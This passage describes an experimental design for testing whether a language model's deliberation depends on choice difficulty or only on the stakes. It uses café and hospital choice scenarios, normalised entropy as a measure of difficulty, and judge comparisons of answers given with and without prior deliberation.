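| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Choose between two cafés, one of which is cheaper, nearer and better liked | Choose between two hospitals, one of which is safer, nearer and has a shorter wait |
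| **Hard** | Choose between two cafés, one cheaper and the other better liked | Choose between two hospitals, one safer and the other with a shorter wait |

In the easy requests, one option is better in every listed respect. In the hard ones, the person has to give something up. An experimenter can check the difficulty by making the model answer immediately many times and seeing how often its choice varies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured variation of this kind with normalised entropy:

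NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that give verdict k. The value is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs divide evenly among the verdicts. In their study, the value predicted which verdicts would change when the researchers reworded a dilemma. Since a model can be consistently wrong, the experimenter should confirm that people also disagree more about the hard requests.

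High stakes can be a good reason to deliberate, because the value of a check depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on how likely one is and how likely the check is to correct it. Checking a hard choice therefore becomes more worthwhile as the stakes rise, but a mistake on an easy choice is so unlikely that there is little reason to check even when the stakes are high.

The easy, high-stakes request is therefore the most informative. A model that deliberates when it is useful should write little about the hospital that is better in every respect, while a model that has learned to use a careful tone for serious subjects should write nearly as much about that hospital as about the difficult choice. A model that deliberates equally over all four requests would be doing so out of habit, regardless of stakes or difficulty.

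The experimenter should count deliberation markers in the trace separately from hedges in the answer, because a developer may have asked for hedging on serious subjects. The requests should also contain the same number of facts and be similar in length, since a medical question can involve real complications that a question about cafés doesn't.

To test function as well, the experimenter could have the model answer each request twice, once after deliberating and once after writing a restatement of the same length, as Reblitz-Richardson did. Informed judges would then compare the two answers without seeing the text that came before them.
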